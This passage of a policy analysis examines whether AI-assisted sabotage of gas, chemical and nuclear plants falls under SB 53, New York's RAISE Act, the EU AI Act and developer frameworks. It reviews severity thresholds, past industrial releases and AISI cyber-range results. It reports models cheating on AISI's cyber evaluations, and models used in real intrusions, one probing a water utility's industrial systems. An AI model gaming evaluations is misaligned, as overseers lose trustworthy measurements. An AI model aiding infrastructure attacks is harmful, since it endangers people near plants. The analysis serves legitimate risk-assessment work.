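| Case | Help with a weapon | Conduct without human oversight | Evading control |
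|---|---|---|---|
| A: person hacks a gas plant | Only if the gas counts as a weapon | No | No |
| B: model hacks a gas plant alone | Doubtful, since it helps nobody | Yes | Only if it has escaped its developer or user |
| C: insider with a model's advice | Only if the gas counts as a weapon | No | No |
| D: person hacks a nuclear or radiological site | Only if the radioactive material counts as a weapon | No | No |

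Case B is the easy one to classify, because a model that hacks a gas plant unsupervised has carried out a cyberattack regardless of whether the gas was a weapon or whether a model can have the state of mind that murder requires.

In case A the plant, the gas and the number of deaths are the same, but a person directs the attack, so the second item no longer applies. The definition is narrower than the legislature's findings at the start of the law, which mention "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking" as a concern without limiting it to autonomous attacks. Those findings only explain why the legislature acted. The model isn't evading control either, because it does what its user asks. Whether the definition covers case A therefore depends on whether the hacker released a chemical weapon.

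Cases A and B may be hard to tell apart in practice. A hacker who approves every step is supervising the model, but one who types in a goal and comes back the next morning arguably isn't, and that attack might qualify as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. As models become able to do more of the work by themselves, more attacks started by people could fall under the second item.

Case A also has to involve "expert-level" help. Finding unknown flaws in a well-defended network would presumably qualify, but helping a beginner get a published exploit to work against a neglected plant might not, even if the attack would have failed without that help. Process-safety advice to the insider in case C fits the term better, since it could replace a specialist engineer.

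The wording also affects what developers must report after an attack. SB 53 gives them 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and such incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. A developer that learned its model had carried out case B would have to file a report. If the gas in case A is not a weapon, the developer could have no duty under SB 53 to report that attack, even after learning that its model had helped kill 200 people.

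### Two ways to read "weapon"

In the narrower sense, a weapon is something made or adapted to cause harm, which excludes a gas storage tank at a water treatment works. In the wider sense, it is anything used to cause harm, such as a car deliberately driven at a crowd. Under the wider definition, the gas in the tank becomes a chemical weapon when a hacker releases it to harm people outside.

The word "release" gives the wider reading some support. It fits a gas more naturally than a bomb, which suggests that the drafters had substances in mind as well as devices. And because the law covers creation *or* release, the attacker need not have made anything. However, "release" fits equally well if one person spreads a nerve agent that another person made. The word shows that the attacker and the maker can be different people, but it does not show that an ordinary industrial gas is a weapon.

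The rest of the definition gives some support to the narrower reading. It covers cyberattacks only where no human meaningfully oversees them. If every hacked plant with a dangerous tank counted as a weapon, the first item would cover some of the human-directed attacks that the legislature left out. A supporter of the wider reading can answer that the three items are alternatives and may overlap, and that the first item would cover only those attacks that release chemical, biological or radioactive material. A person who used a model to black out a city would still be outside the definition.

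Case D is harder to fit than case A because a leaking reactor isn't a "nuclear weapon" in the settled, everyday sense of the term. It is easier to fit in that "radiological weapon" has a less settled meaning, so an argument for covering case D would have to rest on that term. SB 53 names both radiological and nuclear weapons, while Anthropic's main policy no longer names them.

The legislative record doesn't settle whether a sabotaged plant counts as a weapon. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025), repeats the definition without explaining "weapon." It also reports that amendments narrowed the bill to meet opponents' objections, in part by folding a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into "catastrophic risk." That is a mild reason not to read the remaining words broadly. By contrast, the advocacy group ARI summarizes the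 first item as "CBRN attacks," which could easily include an attack on a plant. But ARI was writing about whether SB 53 would make a good federal standard, and it probably chose the phrase for brevity.

### Industrial chemicals in California's Penal Code

Section 11417 of the California Penal Code, which FindLaw reproduces as of January 2026, defines "weapon of mass destruction" for a group of criminal provisions. Part of the definition follows the narrow sense, listing chemical warfare agents such as sarin and mustard. It describes "weaponized" agents as substances that someone has prepared for dissemination, so gas in an ordinary storage tank would not qualify.

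Subdivision (b) closes this gap. If someone intentionally releases a dangerous chemical or hazardous material that industry or commerce generally uses, the release "shall be considered use of a weapon of mass destruction" under two conditions. The person must knowingly use the material with intent to cause harm, and the release must put people or animals at risk of serious injury, illness or death, or endanger the environment. The hacker in case A and the insider in case C both meet these conditions if they meant to hurt people, even though the chemical was ordinary and lawfully stored.

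Case D fits almost as well. The section's radiological weapons include explosive devices and any "act or container designed to release radiological material as a weapon." Hacking a site so that it leaks is arguably an act designed to release such material. A prosecutor could also try to use subdivision (b) if the site used the material commercially.

Section 11417 of the California Penal Code doesn't govern SB 53. Its definitions apply "for the purposes of this article," meaning its own part of the Penal Code. SB 53's definitions are in the Business and Professions Code, don't refer to section 11417, and use a different term, "chemical, biological, radiological, or nuclear weapon." A court could consult the Penal Code on how California legislators use such words, but it wouldn't have to follow it.

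That guidance could be read either way. One could infer that California law already treats an industrial release as a weapon attack, so the legislature had no reason to say so again in 2025. Or one could infer that "weapon" doesn't naturally include industrial chemicals, since the Penal Code needed a special subdivision to cover them, and SB 53 has no such subdivision. The second inference is slightly stronger as a matter of drafting, but the first fits the purpose of SB 53 better. It would be strange for a law about mass-casualty risks to cover help with releasing a stolen cylinder of chlorine but not help with releasing a whole tank of it. However, someone who holds strictly to the narrow sense of "weapon" would say that the stolen cylinder isn't one either.

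The Chemical Weapons Convention defines chemical weapons by purpose. A toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a purpose the treaty permits, such as industry, farming or medicine, and is held in types and quantities that fit that purpose. Chlorine held for treating water is therefore not a weapon, but it arguably becomes one when an attacker takes control of it to poison people. SB 53 doesn't adopt this definition, so the treaty is evidence only that "chemical weapon" can include an ordinary industrial chemical. The treaty doesn't cover harm from radiation, so it doesn't help with case D.

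Both definitions depend on intent, so they leave out accidental releases caused by deliberate intrusions. Suppose an extortionist hacks a gas plant, meaning only to halt production until the owner pays, and causes a leak by mistake. Because the extortionist did not release the gas intentionally or mean to poison anyone, the Penal Code's subdivision on industrial chemicals wouldn't apply, and the gas would be hard to call a chemical weapon under the treaty. A developer that relied on these definitions to bring plants into its chemical category would still miss this attack, although a cyber threshold might cover it.

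### What the exclusions remove

Even if a sabotaged plant counts as a weapon, SB 53 excludes some risks. The most important exclusion covers information a model outputs that the public could already find "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. This affects case C most, because the insider receives only information, and textbooks and trade magazines explain at length how protection layers work.

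This exclusion would probably cover a model that recited a textbook passage. A model that applied the textbook to one plant, using details the insider supplied, would produce information that isn't available in any library. An intermediate case is a model that explains published material to someone who couldn't have understood it alone. The facts are public, but a similar explanation may not exist anywhere. The exclusion depends on whether the information was available, whereas developers measure uplift by whether the model made the attacker more capable. A model can therefore provide real uplift with information that falls under the exclusion.

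This exclusion is less likely to apply to case A. If the model itself scans the network, writes the exploit and runs it, the danger comes from its actions as well as the information it outputs. The same applies to case D.

Another exclusion covers harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute. In the test cases the attack would have failed without the model, so this exclusion probably wouldn't apply, even though hackers use many tools. The law also excludes lawful federal government activity. Loss of equity value is not property damage under the law, so a fall in the plant owner's share price after a leak wouldn't count toward the $1 billion threshold.

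### New York's copy and who could settle the question

The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definition as California's law, with the same three items and exclusions. It also leaves "weapon" and "cyberattack" undefined, so the four cases have the same results as in California. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

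The states differ more in who could clear up the ambiguity. New York's law creates an office within the Department of Financial Services and authorizes it to adopt rules to implement the law. The office could try to specify by rule that a "weapon" includes deliberately released industrial material, though a developer might object that this expands the law instead of implementing it. From 2028, the office's annual report must also include any changes the office recommends to the law.

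California has nothing as direct. Every year, starting by January 1, 2027, its Department of Technology must review the definitions in SB 53 that determine which models and developers the law covers. That review does not have to include the definition of "catastrophic risk." The meaning of "weapon" would more likely come up in a dispute between the state attorney general and a developer, which might not happen until after an attack.

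A wide reading would also have limited effect because, as ARI points out, SB 53 sets no minimum standard for a developer's safeguards. A company could write that it considered sabotage of chemical plants, thought the risk small and planned to do little about it. That would still be better than silence, because the law prohibits the company from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and outsiders could challenge its reasons.

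### Recital 110 of the EU AI Act

Whether a sabotaged plant counts as a weapon matters less under European law. The European Commission's *Recital 110* page lists systemic risks that general-purpose models could pose under the AI Act. A recital gives the reasons for a law and helps people interpret it, but doesn't impose duties. This recital's example of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk is lower barriers to developing, acquiring or using weapons. The words "such as" introduce the example, so the risk isn't limited to weapons.

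The recital also names risks that fit a facility release whether or not the plant counts as a weapon. They include "major accidents," offensive cyber capabilities, and a model's capacity to "control physical systems and interfere with critical infrastructure." Cases A, B and D fit the cyber and infrastructure wording, at least if the site counts as critical. Case C better fits major accidents or the lowering of barriers, because the insider needs a model's knowledge rather than its control of equipment.

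The recital's last example is an event that sets off a chain reaction with effects on "up to an entire city" or community. The AI Act requires that a systemic risk can spread at scale, which is hard for a leak at one plant to meet. The example suggests that harm within one city can still be the kind of effect legislators had in mind. The requirement still applies, but the example makes it harder for a developer to dismiss a release merely because the cloud would not travel far. The CBRN definition in the EU Code of Practice goes further than the recital by referring to "weapons or materials."

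### How Anthropic's compliance framework words the risks

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect. According to its announcement, the framework describes how Anthropic assesses and mitigates "cyber offense, chemical, biological, radiological, and nuclear threats," as well as AI sabotage and loss of control. The framework uses tiers to evaluate models against these categories. A July 2026 summary by Anthropic adds harmful manipulation to the list.

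For CBRN, this scope is wider than in Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, because it includes radiological and nuclear risks and the heading is "threats" instead of weapons. But Anthropic's summaries don't define "threats" or set out the tiers, and OpenAI's governance framework shows that tiers can be much narrower than their category. So the heading alone is weak evidence that Anthropic assesses facility releases as a chemical risk.

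The cyber heading is more likely to cover cases A and D. SB 53 requires developers to consider cyberattacks only when no human meaningfully oversees them, whereas Anthropic describes its category as "cyber offense." If the tiers are as broad as that description, the framework covers a person who uses a Claude model to hack a gas plant or a reactor, whether or not the site counts as a weapon. One likely reason for the extra breadth is that the framework also serves "other regulatory requirements," and the EU Code lists both cyber offence and harmful manipulation.

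This breadth may have legal force, because SB 53 requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. Anthropic could argue that the duty covers only catastrophic risks as the law defines them, and that anything it wrote about human-directed hacking is therefore voluntary. The attorney general could reply that Anthropic put the commitment in the document it published to satisfy the law. Either way, if Anthropic made a material change to the framework, it would have to publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

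Anthropic's June 2026 policy proposal would make the meaning of "weapon" matter less. It would require developers to test for biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control and automated research, but not for chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. Cases A and D would count as offensive cyber operations even with a person in charge, whether or not the plant was a weapon. Developers would have no duty to test whether a model could help the insider in case C, who uses neither a biological weapon nor a cyberattack.

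## Whether facility releases are severe and likely enough to need a threshold

A developer can accept that its framework's wording covers sabotage of a plant and still exclude the risk because it thinks a release would hurt too few people or is too unlikely. Whether a release would hurt too few people depends on the developer's severity threshold, and these thresholds differ greatly between developers. The claim that a release is too unlikely depends on a short record of attacks on industrial sites, in which hackers have started fires and interrupted production but have never caused a mass-casualty release.

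### Where 200 deaths fall

| Severity line | What counts | A release that kills 200 people |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people in one incident, or more than $1 billion in property damage | Above |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | More than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, from one incident | Above |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | Below, unless it also gravely injures many others |
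| Google, "significant" harm (CBRN) | No figure | Probably above |
| Google, "severe" harm | No figure | Unclear |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | Consequences comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19 | Far below |

The World Health Organization has recorded about seven million deaths from COVID-19, which is 140,000 times SB 53's threshold of 50 casualties. Anthropic compares harm to COVID-19 only for novel weapons, but the harm it generally calls "catastrophic" is no closer in scale to 200 deaths.

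OpenAI's two frameworks would treat a release that kills 200 people differently. The Frontier Governance Framework says that the Preparedness Framework "may use different definitions of catastrophic risk." The Preparedness Framework says that OpenAI set a high bar so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety measures address many smaller harms. OpenAI might therefore still guard against such a release, but under the Preparedness Framework the release wouldn't by itself justify a threshold.

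Counting injuries can also change whether a release meets a threshold, since a toxic gas may injure many more people than it kills. A release that killed 20 people and seriously injured 60 would exceed the threshold in SB 53, which counts deaths and serious injuries together, but fall short of the 50 deaths in OpenAI's governance framework. OpenAI introduces that figure with "including," however, so it could still treat a smaller incident as severe.

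Google's cutoffs for the severity of harm could be almost anywhere, because its framework gives no figures, even in the glossary added in April 2026. Most people would call 200 deaths significant, and many would call them severe.

### What two accidents show about scale

In December 1984, about 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate, a pesticide ingredient, escaped from a single tank at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal and drifted over the surrounding neighborhoods at night. The state government confirmed 3,787 deaths. In 2006 the Indian government reported 558,125 injuries, about 3,900 of them severe and permanent. Activists put the deaths several times higher, but even the official figures exceed every line in the table that has a number. Several of the plant's safety systems were out of service that night and many people lived just outside the fence, so Bhopal is closer to a worst case than to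 a typical release.

Bhopal is usually considered an accident, and in 2010 an Indian court convicted former managers of causing death by negligence. Union Carbide, which had an obvious interest in blaming a saboteur, has long maintained that a disgruntled worker deliberately tampered with the tank, but its account has never been widely accepted. If the company were right, the deadliest chemical release on record would be an insider attack much like case C.

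The Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986 during a safety test, and its toll is much harder to compare with the lines. Doctors confirmed acute radiation sickness in 134 people. The Chernobyl Forum, a group of UN agencies and the affected governments, reported that experts had directly attributed fewer than 50 deaths to radiation by mid-2005. It projected up to 4,000 eventual deaths among the most exposed people. Belarus estimated its losses over 30 years at $235 billion.

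Chernobyl was one of history's worst nuclear accidents, but its directly attributed deaths alone fall short of the 50 deaths in OpenAI's governance framework. Its injuries take it past the threshold in SB 53, and Belarus's estimate would take it past the economic threshold in the Preparedness Framework. A developer that counted only early deaths could therefore badly underestimate case D. The Chernobyl reactor lacked the strong containment building that most modern reactors have, so an attack on a reactor with one would probably release less radioactive material.

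Both accidents show what stored material can do once it escapes. Neither shows that an attacker could make it escape.

### What deliberate attacks have done

Hacking has already caused a release, though not a deadly one. In 2000, a former contractor broke into the sewage control system of Maroochy Shire in Australia and spilled about 800,000 litres of raw sewage into parks and waterways.

The most worrying attack so far took place at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia in 2017. Hackers got into the plant's safety system and installed malware, later named Triton, that could have stopped the system from responding to danger. Instead, the malware caused a fault, the safety system automatically shut the plant down, and no toxic release followed. The equipment worked as designed, but the attackers had reached the system that engineers keep separate in case the control system fails, and their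 own mistake exposed them. In 2022, US prosecutors unsealed charges over the attack against an employee of a Russian government research institute.

Hackers caused physical damage in October 2026 when they attacked refrigeration systems in France. Martin (2026) reports in *France blames Iran for fridge cyberattacks, says some caused fires* that they hit around 700 grocery stores, ruined large amounts of food and caused at least 15 fires. They also targeted equipment at several small hydroelectric sites, causing moderate disruption. Estimates put the food losses in the tens of millions of euros, far below the $1 billion line.

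The French attack also reveals an ambiguity in the two thresholds set at 50 casualties or deaths, since both apply to a single incident. If an attacker used one method on ten small gas plants over a weekend and killed 20 people at each, 200 people would die, but a developer could argue that these were ten separate incidents and that none met the threshold. Such a campaign is realistic because attackers who find a flaw in a common controller have good reason to exploit it everywhere at once.

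### What AI has contributed to real intrusions

In the best-documented case, an unknown attacker used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models between December 2025 and February 2026 to break into several government organizations in Mexico, including a water utility that serves the Monterrey area. *AI in the Breach*, by the industrial security company Dragos, describes what the models did there. Dragos examined more than 350 files from the campaign, most of them AI-written attack scripts. One script, which Claude wrote and kept improving, was 17,000 lines long.

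The attacker was already inside the utility's office network and asked Claude to explore it. Claude found a server that connected the office network to industrial equipment, recognized its importance without any prompting about industrial systems, and looked for a way through. It read the vendor's documentation and tried a long list of passwords, but none worked. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the control environment.

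According to Dragos, the models reduced the time and skill the attacker needed, turning days or weeks of tool-building into hours, but added no new industrial capability because the techniques were already public. They also pointed the attacker toward a target, although the attacker had shown no earlier interest in industrial equipment and no real knowledge of it. This matters for case A because many criminals get into the office networks of companies that also run hazardous plants, and a model could identify what else they can reach. But a password stopped this attempt, so it provides no evidence about a plant's physical protections.

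In August 2026, the NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA warned that hackers were using AI-generated scripts against Siemens industrial controllers in the United States. The agencies described the activity as reconnaissance and capability development. SecurityWeek quotes them as calling the scripts an evolution in attackers' capabilities that was "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required." *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools* (Greig, 2026) reports that the agencies listed safety incidents among the possible consequences.

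*AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the same type of device played a key role in attacks on US water systems that summer. Hackers changed the water pressure in some towns, and officials told residents to boil their water as a precaution. Around the time those attacks began, Iran-backed hackers reportedly forced a British power plant to shut down for four days. It isn't clear what kind of plant it was, and the shutdown did not affect the wider electricity supply. Even if AI contributed to all of these attacks, the physical harm was limited.

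Some attackers now use AI routinely. IntelFusions' *Iranian OT hackers add AI to their attack workflow* (2026) summarizes research by the security company Recorded Future on an Iranian group that targets industrial controllers. ("OT," or operational technology, is equipment that runs physical processes.) In October 2024, OpenAI banned accounts that it linked to the group. Two years later, Recorded Future found servers, probably used by the group, with software that gives operators access to several AI models at once. The researchers think the group is likely part of the unit that France blames for the refrigerator attacks, but they haven't tied the servers to those attacks. The attacks are therefore evidence that hackers can cause physical damage, but not evidence of what AI adds.

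Recorded Future also tracks ARTEX, an open-source AI agent that is relevant to case B because it carries out break-ins largely by itself. The number of servers running it rose from 1,506 to 2,978 between October 21 and November 19, 2026. IntelFusions notes that these are servers researchers observed, not confirmed attacks, and that only about one in six stayed online for the full 30 days.

### Reasons to leave the risk out

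People have been hacking industrial sites for more than 25 years, some of them with a government's resources, and none has caused a mass-casualty release. A developer with limited staff could reasonably work on other risks first. When Google decides whether a model's safeguards are good enough, it may consider the "historical incidence and severity of related events," and it can accept weaker safeguards if the data suggest that few people attempt the misuse. But Google does this only after a model has reached one of its levels, so it uses the history to help decide how strong the safeguards must be, not to justify having no level at all.

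Physical protections give a developer a second reason not to set a threshold. Most of the intrusions that involved AI ended long before the attackers would have had to defeat a relief valve, and the attackers in Saudi Arabia failed even after reaching the safety system. This argument is good for well-designed sites in working order, but weaker for a plant like the one at Bhopal, where several of the protections were not operating.

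A developer can also point out that regulators and facility operators already manage the hazard. The NRC requires operators of nuclear power plants to protect safety and security computers against cyberattack, and the Seveso III Directive covers hazardous chemical sites in the EU. Operators can take precautions that no AI developer can, such as storing less gas or moving a tank away from houses. These precautions work whichever model the attacker uses. A threshold at OpenAI restricts only OpenAI's models, and the Iranian group can now choose from several.

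In the United States, however, regulation is weaker for the chemical and water sectors than for the nuclear sector. The federal security program for high-risk chemical sites ended in 2023. The Environmental Protection Agency tried to make water utilities, some of which store chlorine, adopt basic cybersecurity measures, but Sabin reports that it withdrew the policy after states and industry groups challenged it in court. Existing regulation is therefore a fairly strong reason to worry less about a reactor, but a poor one in the case of a water treatment works.

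### Falling severity lines and scarce skills

Those who want developers to include facility releases can reply that the severity cutoffs have fallen. OpenAI set its cutoff in the thousands in April 2025, but the two cutoffs of 50 came into use in 2026, when Google also added its lower CBRN level. A law can now require some developers to consider an incident they could once have called too small, if it also meets the law's other conditions.

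But the lower thresholds are mainly the legal ones. The Preparedness Framework still uses the higher figure, although OpenAI's rewrite may change it. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, gave thousands of deaths as an example of a catastrophe, and its current policy sets a far higher bar. A release that kills 200 people clearly counts as severe under California law, but the voluntary frameworks haven't adopted a threshold that low.

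A stronger argument concerns skills. If attacks on plants have been rare because few people knew how to carry them out, the record will become a poor guide once models can supply that knowledge. *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026) cites security experts who say that the expertise and effort needed to attack operational technology (OT) have often discouraged hackers. In *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026), one expert says that attackers might once have needed to get hold of a device or study its manuals before they could target it. The Critical cyber rating that OpenAI gave Astra suggests that models can now supply some of this skill. Sabin reports that new research in October suggested the same for power and water systems.

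The record could reflect attackers' incentives as well as their skill. Some governments have had capable hackers for decades, and fear of retaliation may have restrained them more than technical difficulty did. After the refrigerator attacks, French officials said Iran would face consequences (Satter and Stargardter, 2026, *French officials accuse Iran of being behind refrigerator hacks*). Most criminals want money, and poisoning a town wouldn't earn them a ransom. AI makes the most difference for people who want to kill on a large scale and don't know how. Nobody has a good estimate of how many such people would choose to attack a plant.

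The lack of any mass-casualty release by hacking since 2000 is also weaker evidence of a low rate than it seems. If such releases happened at a steady average rate of *r* a year, the chance of seeing none in the 26 years from 2000 to 2026 would be e^(−26*r*), which falls to 5 percent when *r* is about 3/26, or 0.12. The record is therefore just about compatible with one release every nine years, and also compatible with one every thousand years. Engineers have good reasons to think the true rate is near the low end, but those come from knowing how plants work, not from the absence of attacks.

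A rough calculation with invented numbers shows which kind of help from a model would matter most. Suppose ten groups a year try to cause a release, each has a 1 in 10 chance of getting into the control system, and a group that gets in has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a deadly release.

| Situation | Groups per year | Chance of getting in | Chance of a deadly release once in | Releases per year |
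|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help from AI | 10 | 1/10 | 1/1,000 | 0.001 |
| AI helps with hacking | 30 | 1/2 | 1/1,000 | 0.015 |
| AI also helps to defeat the protections | 30 | 1/2 | 1/100 | 0.15 |

In this example, AI help with hacking makes a release 15 times more likely, but releases remain rare, at about one every 67 years. If AI also helps attackers defeat the plant's protections, there is a release about every seven years. The intrusions in Mexico and the United States are evidence that AI can help people break in, and perhaps that it encourages more of them to try. They provide almost no evidence about whether AI can help attackers defeat a plant's protections, and the case for a separate threshold depends mostly on that.

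Developers already build safeguards against other risks with little evidence behind them, so the limited evidence for this one doesn't by itself rule out safeguards. In a note in its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI writes that new kinds of risk may need significant safeguards even against "harms that have never been realized." No terrorist has caused a pandemic with an engineered virus, but few people in AI safety think a biological threshold is therefore unnecessary.

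A pandemic could kill millions of people, which is a good reason to accept less evidence that one is likely. An attack that kills a million people has the same expected death toll as a release that kills 200 and is 5,000 times as likely. But potential death tolls don't explain the thresholds for known chemical weapons. The Aum Shinrikyo cult had money, trained chemists and its own production plant, yet its 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway killed 14 people. The case for leaving out facility releases therefore depends on their being unlikely and on models contributing little to them. A developer can't judge either without knowing whether its models can help someone defeat a plant's protections.

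## What chemical, nuclear and cyber tests measure and what safeguards block

To cause a release from a facility by hacking, an attacker has to succeed at four steps in order, each of which takes different skills.

| Link | What the attacker has to do | Test cases that include it |
|---|---|---|
| Network entry | Get into the site's office network and move around in it | A, B, D |
| Control access | Cross from there to the control system | A, B, D |
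| Process knowledge | Understand the process and overcome its protections | A, B, C, D |
| Off-site harm | Release enough material to hurt people beyond the fence | A, B, C, D |

The insider in case C can walk up to the equipment without using the network, so the first thing they need is process knowledge. Evaluators have tested network entry heavily and access to control systems a little. They have published almost nothing on the relevant process knowledge, which is how a plant's protections depend on one another.

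### What the UK institute means by chemistry

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests frontier models, sometimes before release. Its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of work with more than 30 models. AISI treats chemistry and biology as one domain and tests models' scientific knowledge and their ability to write laboratory protocols (step-by-step instructions for an experiment) and work out why an experiment has failed.

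To test knowledge, AISI wrote two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, on subjects such as experiment design and laboratory technique. People with PhDs scored 38 percent on the biology set and 48 percent on the chemistry set, and the best models beat the experts by up to 60 percent. On questions that asked for a protocol, graders scored each answer out of ten, and a score below five meant an essential component was missing. AISI then tried some of the protocols in a laboratory. It also compared non-experts who had a frontier model with non-experts who had only the internet. The odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus were 4.7 times higher for those with a model.

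These tests all cover laboratory bench work, where the aim is to make a small amount of a chemical. They would not show whether a model that is good at explaining a failed reaction also knows a lot about relief valves, or about the other process engineering that keeps tonnes of a chemical inside a vessel.

AISI keeps the details of its high-risk tasks secret and publishes only some of its results, so it may have tested knowledge of chemical or nuclear plants privately. It also assesses models against developers' own thresholds, and those assessments probably leave out whatever the thresholds leave out. Most of the chemical thresholds are about weapons. The two chemical and biological studies that AISI published in October 2026 were both about biology. One examined whether removing data from training makes protein models safer, and the other whether coding agents can rebuild biological tools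 from a published paper.

The Trends Report has headings for cyber, chemistry and biology, autonomy, loss of control, safeguards and societal impacts, but none for nuclear and radiological risk. AISI could still study case D as a cyberattack, though experts in networks rather than reactors would do the work.

### How other public bodies divide the risks

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review chaired by Yoshua Bengio, covers cyberattacks and "biological and chemical weapons" under separate headings. The 2025 edition called the second heading "biological and chemical attacks." Case A fits "attacks," but it fits "weapons" only if a sabotaged gas tank counts as one. The change is weak evidence of a narrower scope, because the editors may have made it without considering sabotage of plants. Neither heading mentions nuclear risk.

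The main US body for testing models is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. When the Commerce Department gave CAISI its present name in June 2025, it told the center to focus on demonstrable risks, with cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. These categories are close to the ones Anthropic and OpenAI use and leave the same gap for case C.

In November 2024, CAISI's predecessor set up a task force with several other agencies, including the Department of Energy and its national laboratories, to cover areas including radiological and nuclear security, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, and critical infrastructure. The group would have the hackers, chemists and reactor engineers needed to test a facility release from start to finish, but listing these areas didn't commit the group to testing them in combination. The joint assessment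 that AISI and CAISI published in July 2026 covered only cyber, and found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, trailed the leading closed American models.

### Network entry

Evaluators used to measure hacking skill mainly with short puzzles, in which a model has to find a flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of text. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that these puzzles were too simple and unrealistic, and that they represented defensive monitoring poorly. The institute therefore moved on to cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to work through on its own.

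High scores on each separate step of causing a release from a chemical or nuclear facility would not prove that a model could complete the whole sequence. One cyber range in the Trends Report had nine stages. AISI published results for the first three, each tested in isolation, and found that models increasingly completed the first but seldom the other two. It saw something similar in biology, where models could find the pieces of a DNA design but struggled to put them together in the right order.

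Models have since become much better at long attacks. The Last Ones, an AISI cyber range, simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*.

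The next big step came in December, with AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is AISI's hardest range so far. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that it simulates the office IT of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. Despite its name, the range doesn't simulate a power station and has no industrial equipment. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike in earlier ranges, AISI didn't deliberately leave a route for the models to find.

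| Model | Completed runs that solved Zero Energy | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The times come from *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The five hours in the headline refers to the fastest run. Both successful models did original security research and built their own tools, something AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

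This result is alarming for a plant owner, but incomplete. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and no security team was watching the network. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, although they had no login credentials. Thesis9 reports that they effectively began as if an attacker already had a foothold. Zero Energy is therefore strong evidence that models can take over a well-protected network from the inside, but weaker evidence that they can break in from outside. AISI plans to test the two separately in the next version.

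*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation by the security company Irregular, reached a more cautious conclusion. The model scored 100 percent on simulated network attacks and on finding and exploiting flaws, but only 52 percent on evading detection, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular judged that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but saw no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets."

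AISI says its results support OpenAI's Critical rating, which requires success against hardened targets. AISI's and Irregular's findings can both be right if Irregular uses a stricter standard for "hardened," or if its targets were better defended against an intruder whose activity is easy to detect. Many plants that store toxic gas would not meet either standard, so the disagreement matters more for case D than for case A.

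### Control access

AISI also has a range with an industrial control system, called Cooling Tower. In early 2026, AISI tested seven models on two ranges, one corporate and one industrial. The industrial attack had seven steps, and even the best models completed fewer than two on average. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that no model had finished Cooling Tower when AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that spring.

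This changed within weeks. On May 13, AISI announced that a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview had completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *UK AISI Appraisal Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks* and *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. Ten attempts are too few to tell how reliable the model was, since the result is compatible with a true success rate of about 7 to 65 percent. But even one success shows that a model could complete the attack in May, and both Astra models came later.

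Scores on narrower tests would not have predicted that Mythos Preview would be the first model to complete the industrial range. It passed 68.6 percent of AISI's expert-level cyber tasks, while GPT-5.5 passed 71.4 percent. A failure on such a range is also hard to interpret, because a model can get stuck in the office network and never reach a controller. In that case, its score doesn't measure its skill with industrial equipment.

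AISI also reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that exploits a weakness in the test setup may appear to have completed an attack that it couldn't carry out elsewhere. But the institute has found that evaluators underestimate models' abilities when they limit how much computing the models can use. Both errors could affect results from an industrial range.

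The consultancy Booz Allen ran the closest thing to a test of the whole chain, putting AI models in an isolated laboratory with real industrial equipment. Townsend (2026), in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*, reports that the models met every objective in eight scenarios. In one, a model that started from a compromised device at the edge of the network reached the control network in just over 16 minutes. The models hadn't seen the systems before, but they adapted when blocked and moved physical equipment.

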